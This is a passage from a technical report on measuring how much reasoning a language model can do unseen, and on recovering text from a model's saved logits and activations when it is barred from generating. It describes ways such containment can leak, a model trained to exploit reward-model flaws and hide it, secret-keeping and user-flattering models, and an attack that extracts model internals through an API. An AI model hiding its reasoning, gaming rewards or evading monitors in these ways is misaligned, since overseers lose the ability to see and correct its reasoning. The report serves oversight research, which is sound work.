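*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes a disagreement over how low the limit must be to be reassuring. Fabien Roger has proposed that a model still reasons mainly in text if no more than 100,000 operations pass between readable tokens. Geoffrey Irving, who had asked experts on circuits, replied that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low. The evidence on time horizons supports Irving. According to the post, tests on open models suggest that about 1.3 times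 as many layers is enough to double the horizon, although the models also differed in other ways and the post's author is not very confident in the figure. If that is roughly right, a seemingly small change in depth can make a large difference to what a model can do unseen.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left the choice of readable points largely to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, later proposed a stricter rule. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce ordinary human material there, such as text or code, and if it still outputs only tokens from that vocabulary. Developers must also not have retrained the model to use those tokens as a code for some other kind of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d entries and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

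depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a model with 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, reading 1,000 tokens, this gives 32 × (48 + 10 + 17), or 2,400. No open model that reasons in text exceeded 17,000, and depth has grown slowly for years. These figures aren't directly comparable with Brown-Cohen and colleagues', because the two papers allow different basic operations.

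Developers can calculate this number before they train a model, which is its main advantage over testing. However, the calculation doesn't account for how training changes the text. If a model's chain of thought turns into gibberish during ordinary training, the rule still counts every token as readable. The number therefore puts an upper limit on how much a model can work out between tokens, but it doesn't show whether the tokens reveal the reasoning.

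### Going through the same layers more than once

A developer can increase depth without adding layers by sending the vectors through some of the layers more than once. In this design, called a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers returns to the start of the block, and no token comes out between passes. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reports that part of Astra works this way.

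OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's last models before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as they were. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of their co-authors, had raised a different concern, that OpenAI might be able to easily increase the number of loops later. The number varies widely among published models. Huginn, a small research model, was trained with up to 32 loops and can run with 64, while the largest published looped model uses two.

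Two loops through 32 layers are about as deep as one pass through 64, but Subramani suspects that looping has a benefit beyond depth because it gives the network more than one chance to look up a fact. Suppose the weights for one fact are in layer 20 and the weights for a fact that depends on it are in layer 10. An ordinary transformer retrieves the first fact too late for layer 10 to use it, whereas a looped one passes the vector through layer 10 again. This could explain why Astra improved so much at chains of facts, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test it.

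A ban on feedback doesn't affect looping, because all the loops run before the network outputs its logits. A laboratory that permits a looped model "one forward pass" would also have to specify how many loops the pass may include.

### Drafting a whole block at once

A text-diffusion model can predict many new tokens in a single pass, while an ordinary language model predicts only the one that follows its input. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from a Gemma 4 model, predicts 256 at once. It starts with a block of random tokens after the prompt, and each pass produces a probability distribution for every position in the block. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) describes how a program turns these distributions into text. The program draws a token for each position, keeps those the model is confident about, replaces the others with new random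 tokens, and runs the network again. A block usually takes 12 to 16 passes, with a maximum of 48.

A laboratory would therefore get a 256-token draft, without any feedback, from one pass over a prompt and a random block prepared in advance. The draft would probably be rough, because the program draws each token separately. If the model assigned equal probability to "New York" and "Los Angeles", the program could draw "New Angeles". Correcting that takes a second pass, with the results of the first included in its input.

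After each pass, DiffusionGemma feeds the next one the tokens it has drawn and, for each position, a vector that averages the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. If people can't read these vectors, the opaque path runs through all 48 passes, and the depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read them, each pass counts separately and the ratio falls to 1.1.

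Engels and colleagues tested this by limiting the information in the vectors. When they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, with their exact probabilities, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% also worked, and most of these tokens were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. They conclude that the model is nearly as transparent as Gemma 4, although later words can influence earlier ones during drafting, which makes its reasoning harder to follow.

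The rule Sheffield and colleagues proposed seems to lead to the opposite conclusion, because it excludes mixtures of token embeddings. Mixtures don't occur in ordinary text, so the model may have learned to use them in ways the individual words don't suggest. Whether DiffusionGemma is shallow or very deep therefore depends on whether people can read a list of likely next tokens with their probabilities.

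### Reasoning in vectors

Latent-reasoning models reason without generating tokens. In COCONUT, a design from Meta, the network's final vector is fed directly back as the next input, and the model produces text only when it answers. The total depth is the depth of one pass times the number of these steps. For the 32-layer model above, 1,000 steps would raise the depth from 2,400 to about 2.4 million.

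Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the returning vectors as unreadable but mention that the logit lens might decode them. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tried the logit lens on a tiny three-layer model with six silent steps. The model's task was to start with a number, then repeatedly multiply by the next input and add one, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. From the inputs 3, 4 and 5, it should compute 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16. They could read the intermediate result, 13 here, during the silent steps, with an average probability between 36% and 71%. When the task had two intermediate results, they could read both.

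With four or more multiplications, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results. They explain this by the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 and adding one turns both 13 and 18 into 31 when only the remainder after dividing by 50 is kept, so the model can sometimes get the right answer without keeping track of earlier results. With a prime divisor, multiplication never merges two values unless the multiplier is zero. Accuracy dropped with prime divisors, and the readable steps mostly disappeared. The lens worked on the shortest problems but showed only the end of the reasoning on longer ones, where a reader would need it more. Results from a model this small may not apply to large ones.

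Such a model would remove much of the protection a laboratory gets from banning generated text, because it could take thousands of steps over a fixed input before producing its first logits. To limit its reasoning, the laboratory would have to count the returning vectors as feedback and forbid those too.

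## How text can be rebuilt from logits and activations

People can recover text from a model's saved logits and activations by feeding its top-ranked tokens back into it, training a second model on its logits, or having another model describe its activations in sentences. The first method requires running the original model again, but the other two can start from the saved data.

### Feeding the model's choices back in

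A researcher who extends "the key opens" by typing in the toy model's top-ranked token after each of three passes is doing greedy decoding by hand, though they might call it three separate readings of the logits. The result is the same text that a chatbot program would produce. Only a rule against feeding the model's output back in as input prevents researchers from generating text this way.

Feedback is harder to spot in Jacobi decoding, which engineers use to generate text faster. *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding using Jacobi Forcing* (2025) credits the method to Song and colleagues in 2021 and Santilli and colleagues in 2023. The program puts n filler tokens after the prompt. One forward pass gives a prediction at every position, so the program can replace all n fillers at once with the model's top choices and run the model on the result. It repeats this until a pass changes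 nothing. In the notation of *XPress* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, the rule is

y_t^(k+1) = arg max_y p(y | c, y_(<t)^(k))

Here c is the prompt, y_t^(k) is the token at position t after k passes, and y_(<t)^(k) stands for all the tokens between the prompt and that position. The arg max picks the most probable token. Starting from three full stops, the toy model might go through these steps:

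| Pass | Tokens placed after "the key opens" | The model's top choices for those positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | . . . | the the the |
| 2 | the the the | the door key |
| 3 | the door key | the door . |
| 4 | the door . | the door . |

The first token depends only on the prompt, so it is correct after one pass. The second depends on the prompt and the first token, so it is correct after two. By the same reasoning, all n tokens are correct after at most n passes, and they exactly match the text from ordinary greedy decoding. The fourth pass in the table only confirms that nothing changes.

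The method saves time when some of the later guesses are right early. According to *XPress*, an ordinary model rarely settles more than one token per pass. *CLLMs* (2024) and later work train models to settle several at once, and *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding using Jacobi Forcing* reports generating text up to about four times as fast. Limiting the number of rounds of feedback would therefore restrict such a model less than an ordinary one.

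Every input in the table has the same length, and the program never appends a token. But from the second row on, the input contains the model's own earlier choices, so a rule against feedback should cover it, even though the third row on its own looks like a normal pass over a short text. A laboratory that keeps its inputs fixed could run only the first row, which gives one reliable token and two guesses about what follows a meaningless full stop.

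### What prepared inputs can recover

Suppose the laboratory wants the model's ten-token answer to a question. With feedback, this takes ten passes. Without feedback, the laboratory has to prepare an input in advance for whatever the model might choose. The question alone gives the first token. To be sure of getting the second, the laboratory needs one input for each possible first token, which is V inputs for a vocabulary of V tokens. To be sure of the tenth, it needs one for every possible run of nine tokens, or V⁹ inputs. (These also supply the earlier tokens.)

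With the toy vocabulary of five tokens, V⁹ is 1,953,125 inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000, it is 10⁴⁵, which is too many to run. But if the researchers could narrow each of the nine tokens to two candidates, they would need only 512 inputs. The ban on feedback therefore gives much less protection when the answer is easy to guess, although the researchers also learn less from such an answer.

A more practical method is to write several complete answers and compare how probable each is under the model. The researchers run the question followed by each answer, then multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The answers should be of similar length, because each extra token multiplies the result by a number below one, which tends to give longer answers lower scores. Keeping only the most likely of 1,024 answers gives the researchers at most 10 bits of information, however long the answers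 are, while keeping the full ranking could give them up to log₂(1,024!), or about 8,770 bits.

They could also ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The answers alone give at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 59 tokens at the maximum of 17 bits each. The limit is far higher if they also keep the logits behind each answer.

| Procedure | Passes | Most the laboratory can learn | Who writes the words |
|---|---|---|---|
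| Feedback | 10 | 10 tokens (170 bits) | The model |
| Every possible prefix | Up to V⁹ | The same 10 tokens | The model, because the program lists every possibility |
| Likeliest of 1,024 prepared answers | 1,024 | 10 bits | The researchers, though the model's scores select the answer |
| 1,000 yes-or-no questions | 1,000 | 1,000 bits | The researchers write the questions, and the model supplies "yes" or "no" |

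Prepared answers limit what the model can express as well as how many bits it can send. The winning answer contains only the arguments its author put there. The model might still rank a misleading answer first, but it can't compose a new one for a particular reader. If the researchers have another language model write the 1,024 answers, the reader is exposed to that model's arguments instead.

A laboratory could let the model choose the words without feedback by preparing ten inputs, with the first asking for the first word of the answer, the second for the second word, and so on. This would work only if the model arrived at the same complete answer in each pass. It might do so with a famous quotation it has memorised, but it would probably fail with a newly composed reply, since Xu and colleagues found that a model's vectors usually predict only a token or two ahead. A rule against feedback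 therefore limits the model's writing partly because current models do little planning ahead.

### Training a second model on stored logits

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. At each position in a text, the training procedure compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q:

loss = Σ_i p_i · ln(p_i / q_i)

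This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. If a student gave all five toy tokens a probability of 0.2 after "the key opens", its loss there would be about 0.76. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss over many positions. The student reads the same prepared texts as the teacher, so training doesn't require sampling any tokens from the teacher.

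Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They called the teacher's probabilities soft targets, in contrast to the single correct answer that ordinary training uses. They also used a high temperature T for both models, which makes the less likely options more prominent. At a temperature of 2, the toy probability of "the" falls from 0.72 to 0.48 and that of "key" rises from about 0.01 to 0.05. Their full loss was a weighted average:

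loss = a · T² · (loss on soft targets) + (1 − a) · (loss on correct answers)

The weight a balances the two parts. The factor T² compensates for a higher temperature, which shrinks the training signal from the soft targets by about that factor. The loss for the soft targets is cross-entropy, which differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the student.

Someone could use a laboratory's record of logits on fixed inputs as soft targets to train a student model, if the record covered enough documents, and then generate text with the student. If the student matched the teacher, the model that produced the logits, on every possible input, its text would be statistically the same as the teacher's. A real student would match less well, particularly on inputs unlike those in the record. A student that starts with random weights would also need enough text to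 learn the language itself, while one that starts as an existing language model would only have to learn how the teacher differs from it.

The student would choose its own words, but it would have learned how to do so from the teacher. A laboratory that has the teacher's weights gains little from this, because it could generate text from the teacher directly. The risk comes more from people who have the record but not the weights, or from another team that trains a model on the record without thinking of it as the teacher's output.

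### What unrelated logits can teach

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from outputs that appear unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Training a student on a teacher's logits may therefore be unsafe even when the texts have nothing to do with the teacher's dangerous abilities or aims. The paper's simplest demonstration used a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

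Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network had 13 logits, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. They trained the teacher on 50,000 images of digits using only the ten digit logits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher, and they trained it only on 60,000 images of random noise, to match the teacher's three meaningless logits. When they showed the student real digits and read its ten digit logits, the student classified 55% of them correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

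This is possible because all 13 logits depend on the same inner layers. When the teacher learns to recognise digits, its inner layers change, and so do the three spare logits. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the spare logits change with the weights. The spare logits then change by about JΔ. A student that still has the old weights takes one training step to close this gap. With a squared-error loss and a step size of η, it moves by

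s = η · Jᵀ J Δ

and the dot product of its step with the teacher's change is

Δ · s = η · |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so for small changes the student never moves against the teacher's direction. If it moves at all, it moves partly in the direction that made the teacher better at digits.

The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same random weights. Otherwise, the gap between their spare logits mostly reflects their different starting weights, and closing it needn't move the student towards the teacher. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this with a similar network in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The student reached 75.16% accuracy when it shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.52% when it did not. The teacher also has to stay fairly close to its starting weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the student's accuracy rose as the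 teacher first moved away from the shared weights, then fell as it moved further.

Real training takes many steps, and the effect at each step is tiny. Kitkana and Arora found that the direction that matched the three spare logits was almost at right angles to the direction that improved digit recognition, with a slight overlap on 78% of steps. When they removed the overlap at each step, the student matched the logits just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, so the overlap had taught it the digits.

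Noise taught the student more than real digits did. Li, Ying and colleagues explain that noise varies in every direction and so exercises more of the network than images of digits do. They found a similar pattern in a version of the experiment with a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the teacher a hidden preference for cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those sequences named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of replies, up from 3.1% before training. Sequences from a teacher with no preference had no effect. When they varied the teacher's prompts, random numbers passed on the preference much better than medical questions did (90.8% against 34.3%).

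In those tests the teacher had to write the training data, which a laboratory that forbids generation wouldn't have. Another test by Li and colleagues comes closer to using saved activations. They trained students to match only a random subset of the 3,584 entries in the teacher's hidden vector. With 500 entries, students named the cat about 88% of the time, and with two to five entries they still named it 50% to 63% of the time. So deleting most of a saved vector may not remove a trait from it.

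The effect in language models is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a training method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student, trained with a system prompt that named ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under one that named Qwen. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

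The digit network shows that LoRA isn't always necessary, because the student there trained all its weights. The mechanism may differ in language models, though. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect in those models to a fixed vector that the student learns to add to its activations. In the nearest equivalent for a digit network, where the student could adjust only its constant terms, it stayed close to 10%. The digit results are therefore good evidence that unrelated logits can carry a trait, but they reveal little about how often this happens in large models. The students most at risk are those that start from the same base model as the teacher, which is also the most likely arrangement within one company.

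### Decoders that describe activations in sentences

A lens translates a vector into single words, while an activation decoder is a language model that takes the vector as input and writes about it in sentences. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the two methods that began this work in 2024, Patchscopes and LatentQA. Patchscopes copies a vector from one run of a model into another run, where the prompt is a request for something like the name of a city. It needs no training when both runs use the same model. LatentQA trains the decoder on questions and answers about activations.

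Activation oracles extend LatentQA to a wider range of questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and train it to read that model's vectors. The prompt gives the layer number, then a row of placeholder tokens, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the copy's second layer, a program adds one activation v to the vector h at each placeholder:

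h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The fraction scales v to a length of one, and multiplying by |h| makes it as long as h, the vector already there. The oracle then generates an answer as usual.

Each oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about hidden instructions a chatbot had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest asked the oracle to reproduce up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one high-end processor.

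Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on secret-keeping models from Cywiński and colleagues, using activations from prompts that directly asked for the secret. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. All the activations came from the prompt, so a laboratory with fixed inputs could do the same. But they warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and rarely expresses uncertainty, because it was not trained to.

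Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by checking a description against the vector itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbalizer turns a vector h into a description z of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. Training reduces the squared distance between the two vectors:

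loss = average of |h − reconstructor(z)|²

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train them on summaries written by Claude, because without this step the verbalizer produces nonsense. They score the result by the fraction of the vectors' variation that the reconstructor recovers. Training on the summaries alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

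In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended its second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, so the description had captured something the model used, although the test required the model to write.

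They also examined a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it does so. The J-lens had shown "reward" and "bias" in this same model. The decoder's descriptions mentioned reward models in sentences, even for generic prompts, and sometimes named the invented Oxford study from which the model had learned about the flaws. Auditing agents that used the decoder could find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data.

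In each case, the decoder chooses the words and the activations supply some of the content. But the decoder is a retrained copy of the same model that the laboratory wanted to keep from writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer might report honestly even when the original model would deceive, because training rewards it for putting as much of the vector as possible into words. They haven't shown this for a model that is trying to mislead its readers.

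The laboratory could use an unrelated model as the decoder, but current methods lose most of their accuracy that way. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used Ministral to read activations from Llama, accuracy fell from 79% to zero on questions about countries' currencies and from 84% to 20% on questions about athletes' sports. An earlier version of the same model may work better. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original models and used them to read the secret-keeping versions without further training. Those versions differed from the originals only in a few ways, so it is less clear how well an old decoder would read a much more capable successor.

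### Whether a sentence comes from the activations

A decoder is a language model with its own knowledge, so it can answer correctly without using the activations. The simplest check is to remove them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave Llama only the original text and the question, and it answered 64% of factual questions correctly. With the activations, a decoder trained on LatentQA also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. For Ministral, the text alone did better than either decoder. These questions therefore can't show whether a decoder gets any information from the activations that it couldn't get from the text.

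A better check uses facts that only the model under study was trained on. The same researchers trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. The model could supply these facts when given only a person's name, but neither decoder recovered any of them from its activations. The researchers then trained the decoder, but not the model, on the invented facts. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, since the activations could not contain the facts. The LatentQA decoder scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question, so its correct answers came from its own training.

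Activation oracles did better on a similar test that assigned real foods and sports to fictional people. Oracles for open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never learned these facts and the prompt contained only a name, so the improvement over guessing must have come from the activations. This is the clearest evidence here that a decoder can put a model's own knowledge into words, although most of the answers were wrong.

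Decoders also favour some words regardless of their input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested for this on a set of models, each with a different secret word, by counting how often the decoder named each secret when describing a model that had another one. Most such errors were rare, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the word "book" appeared in 40% of descriptions of models with other secrets. Its appearance in a description of the model whose secret is "book" is therefore weak evidence that the decoder detected the secret.

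Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can identify a vector without describing it truthfully, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder's description is true. An experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this. The researchers prepared one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary summaries by Claude, and another with summaries that Claude had made false on purpose. After training, the first recovered 0.70 of the variation and the second 0.68, even though 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible given the text. The false summaries still quoted the last token correctly, and descriptions of the last token alone recovered 0.67.

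The autoencoder with the honest start was also unreliable: only 7.6% of its claims were plausible by the end. Larger models do better. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of claims about its details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

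Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims one at a time with false alternatives and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Of 1,517 specific claims from a released decoder, only about 2% made a detectable difference when changed. The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of test often missed information that was known to be in the vector. In small artificial worlds where every fact was known, the autoencoder's verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer made a false statement and the reconstructor used it to recover something else. A separately trained reconstructor made much less use of these statements.

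Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and found that the reconstruction got only slightly worse. That rules out codes that depend on exact wording. The test wouldn't catch a verbalizer that always wrote "mirror" when the vector was about a lamp, because the French translation would also be about a mirror.

Researchers have begun to change the training to reduce false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had the second model predict the range of vectors that fit a description instead of a single vector. This slowed the growth of false claims in three model families. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage that rewards true claims about the text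 and penalises false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Bazzani and Mossing also had Qwen3-8B judge a writer's native language, a blogger's age group, or the period of a book. The model was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the activations held information that the model didn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a laboratory with a stronger model it trusts might learn more by giving that model the document.

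A decoder's failure to mention a concept is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept can be present there without the oracle being able to put it into words. An oracle's written answers can also leave out information that its own logits contain. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle whether a model was flattering its user. Its written answers were right half the time, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. The gap between its logits for "Yes" and "No" separated flattering from non-flattering cases much better, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

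For open-ended answers, Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only when at least eight of the ten responses agree. In the secret-word game, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases yielded an answer.

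## How products, auditors and laws classify logits

Companies that sell access to language models show customers only some of the next-token probabilities, or none. Auditors mostly treat logits as part of a model's internals, while lawmakers define a model's outputs broadly enough to include them. These classifications affect who can see the logits and what a laboratory has to report when it runs an unreleased model, though none of these groups was trying to settle whether a model can communicate through its logits.

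### What customers can see

Customers' programs usually access a commercial model through an API, an interface for sending text and receiving a reply. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the output probabilities. In the toy example, the log-probability of "the" after "the key opens" is ln 0.72, or −0.33, and that of the full stop is −1.83.

OpenAI offers log-probabilities for some models. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user shows a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each step from GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't write a chain of thought before it answers. For the GPT-5 series, a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". The user who started a third thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them from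 GPT-5.1 by turning its reasoning off, but they disappeared again when the reply had to follow a fixed data format.

Google added log-probabilities to its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box", but this overstates what the feature shows, which is the probabilities of a few possible next tokens. Documentation from LangChain, a software library for building on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 candidate tokens per step for Google's models. Google later withdrew the feature from newer models. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that their requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 worked until the service suddenly began to reject them. J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this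 was a bug or a decision. The reply, which gave no reason, was that the system was working as intended and no longer returned log-probabilities for the 3.X models.

An older feature of OpenAI's API was much closer to what a laboratory does with fixed inputs. It returned log-probabilities for the tokens of the customer's own prompt, so a customer could submit a finished text and see how likely each word was according to the model. The company removed the combination of settings that allowed this in 2023. In the replacement API, customers could get log-probabilities only as annotations on tokens that the model generated.

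These limits apply to customers. A company's own researchers can still read every logit of a model whose API returns none.

### What outsiders worked out from the numbers

Companies have commercial reasons to hide logits. Competitors could use them to distil a model, and in March 2024 two research teams showed that logits also reveal facts about the model's design. Both teams used the bottleneck described earlier, in which one fairly short vector determines the whole list of logits.

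In the toy model, the vector (−0.5, −1) gives the five logits (2.5, −2, −1.5, 0.5, 1), and (1, 1) gives (−3, 3, 1, 0, −2). A third vector, (0.5, 0), gives (−0.5, 1, −0.5, 0.5, −1), which is the sum of the first two lists. Every other list this model can produce is also a combination of those two. An outsider who collects enough lists can find that only two are independent and so learn that the hidden vector has two entries, without seeing the vector or the weights.

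The APIs returned only the top few log-probabilities, but they also let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. By raising different tokens in turn, a customer could get each one into the top few and rebuild the full list of logits, up to an added constant. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For under $20, they found that the models' hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries, and recovered their unembedding matrices up to an unknown linear transformation. They also found the exact size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden vectors, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers.

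In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently made a rougher estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 lists, and the number of independent ones stopped growing somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted lists can only raise the count.

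OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the attack by Carlini and colleagues, to block it or make it more expensive. Their paper had suggested that companies stop customers from adjusting logits, replace the adjustment with a list of banned tokens, or refuse any request that combined adjusted logits with log-probabilities. The last option would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding noise to the logits could also work, but might make them less useful to honest customers.

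Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call the leak a feature, because customers could use it to check which model a company was serving. The set of logit lists a model can produce works as its signature. If the logits for a prompt changed but the signature didn't, the company had probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A completely new signature would suggest that it had retrained the whole model. In a test on saved versions of the small open model Pythia-70M, a list of logits matched the signature of the version that produced it, but not those of the versions just before and after.

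The signature test shows that logits carry information about the model itself, and it works even when the reader doesn't know the input. But it identifies only the model's last matrix, the unembedding matrix, so two models that share this matrix would have the same signature even if they had different aims.

A laboratory's record of logits from fixed inputs could reveal the same facts about a model's design. Five prepared documents of 1,000 tokens each produce 5,000 full lists of logits, more than the 4,096 needed for a model whose hidden vectors have 4,096 entries. Anyone who copied the file could probably work out the width and recover the unembedding matrix up to a linear transformation without querying the model.

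### Where auditors draw the line

AI auditors classify their access by how much of the system they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings. The paper's examples include sampling probabilities and the activations of inner neurons. White-box access is unrestricted, so the auditor can see all weights, activations and gradients (the rates of change used in training) and can retrain the model.

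*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme in more detail. It classifies access to a model's raw chain of thought as black-box, and access to log-probabilities, logits and inner activations as grey-box. Full access to logits and activations, including the ability to change the model's internal states, is white-box.

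In this scheme, an auditor who reads ten pages of a model's private reasoning has shallower access than one who reads a single logit. That order makes sense for an audit, where the levels describe which methods an evaluator can use and how much of a company's design the evaluator might expose. With log-probabilities, for example, an evaluator needs fewer samples but can also work out the model's width. A laboratory worried about manipulation would instead rank the ten pages of reasoning highest.

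The boundary is also less settled than the colours suggest:

- *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to log-probabilities as a level of its own, separate from black-box access.
- *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as seeing a model's outputs but not its weights, activations or "intermediate computations". The final logits could fall on either side of that definition, since they are the last thing the network computes and the first thing the sampling program uses.
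- *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), on investigating incidents after the fact, uses "grey-box" for a company that runs someone else's model and has its logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not the weights. On that definition, log-probabilities would be grey-box evidence if the company had happened to log them.

Activations are classified as internal more consistently than logits are. Reading them with the logit lens also requires the unembedding matrix, and the J-lens requires gradients from the whole network. In Casper and colleagues' table of methods, interpretability work requires at least what they call de facto white-box access, which lets an auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy its weights. Someone with only saved activations would have grey-box access and could train probes on them, but would have to ask the developer for lens readings.

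All these schemes assume that deeper access includes the shallower kinds. A laboratory that runs a model only on fixed inputs breaks this assumption. Its researchers hold the weights, so they have white-box access in principle, but they have given up the most basic black-box method, which is to ask the model a question and read its reply. An audit report that recorded only "white-box access" would omit this. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should disclose their methods as well as their access, and here they would have to disclose that they did not let the model generate text.

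Audit categories have some influence on regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the code's three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. If regulators adopted this, a developer aiming for the middle standard, "the state of the art", would be expected to let evaluators see logits. More people could then see the logits of a model that its developer considered too dangerous to talk to.

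### What the laws count as an output

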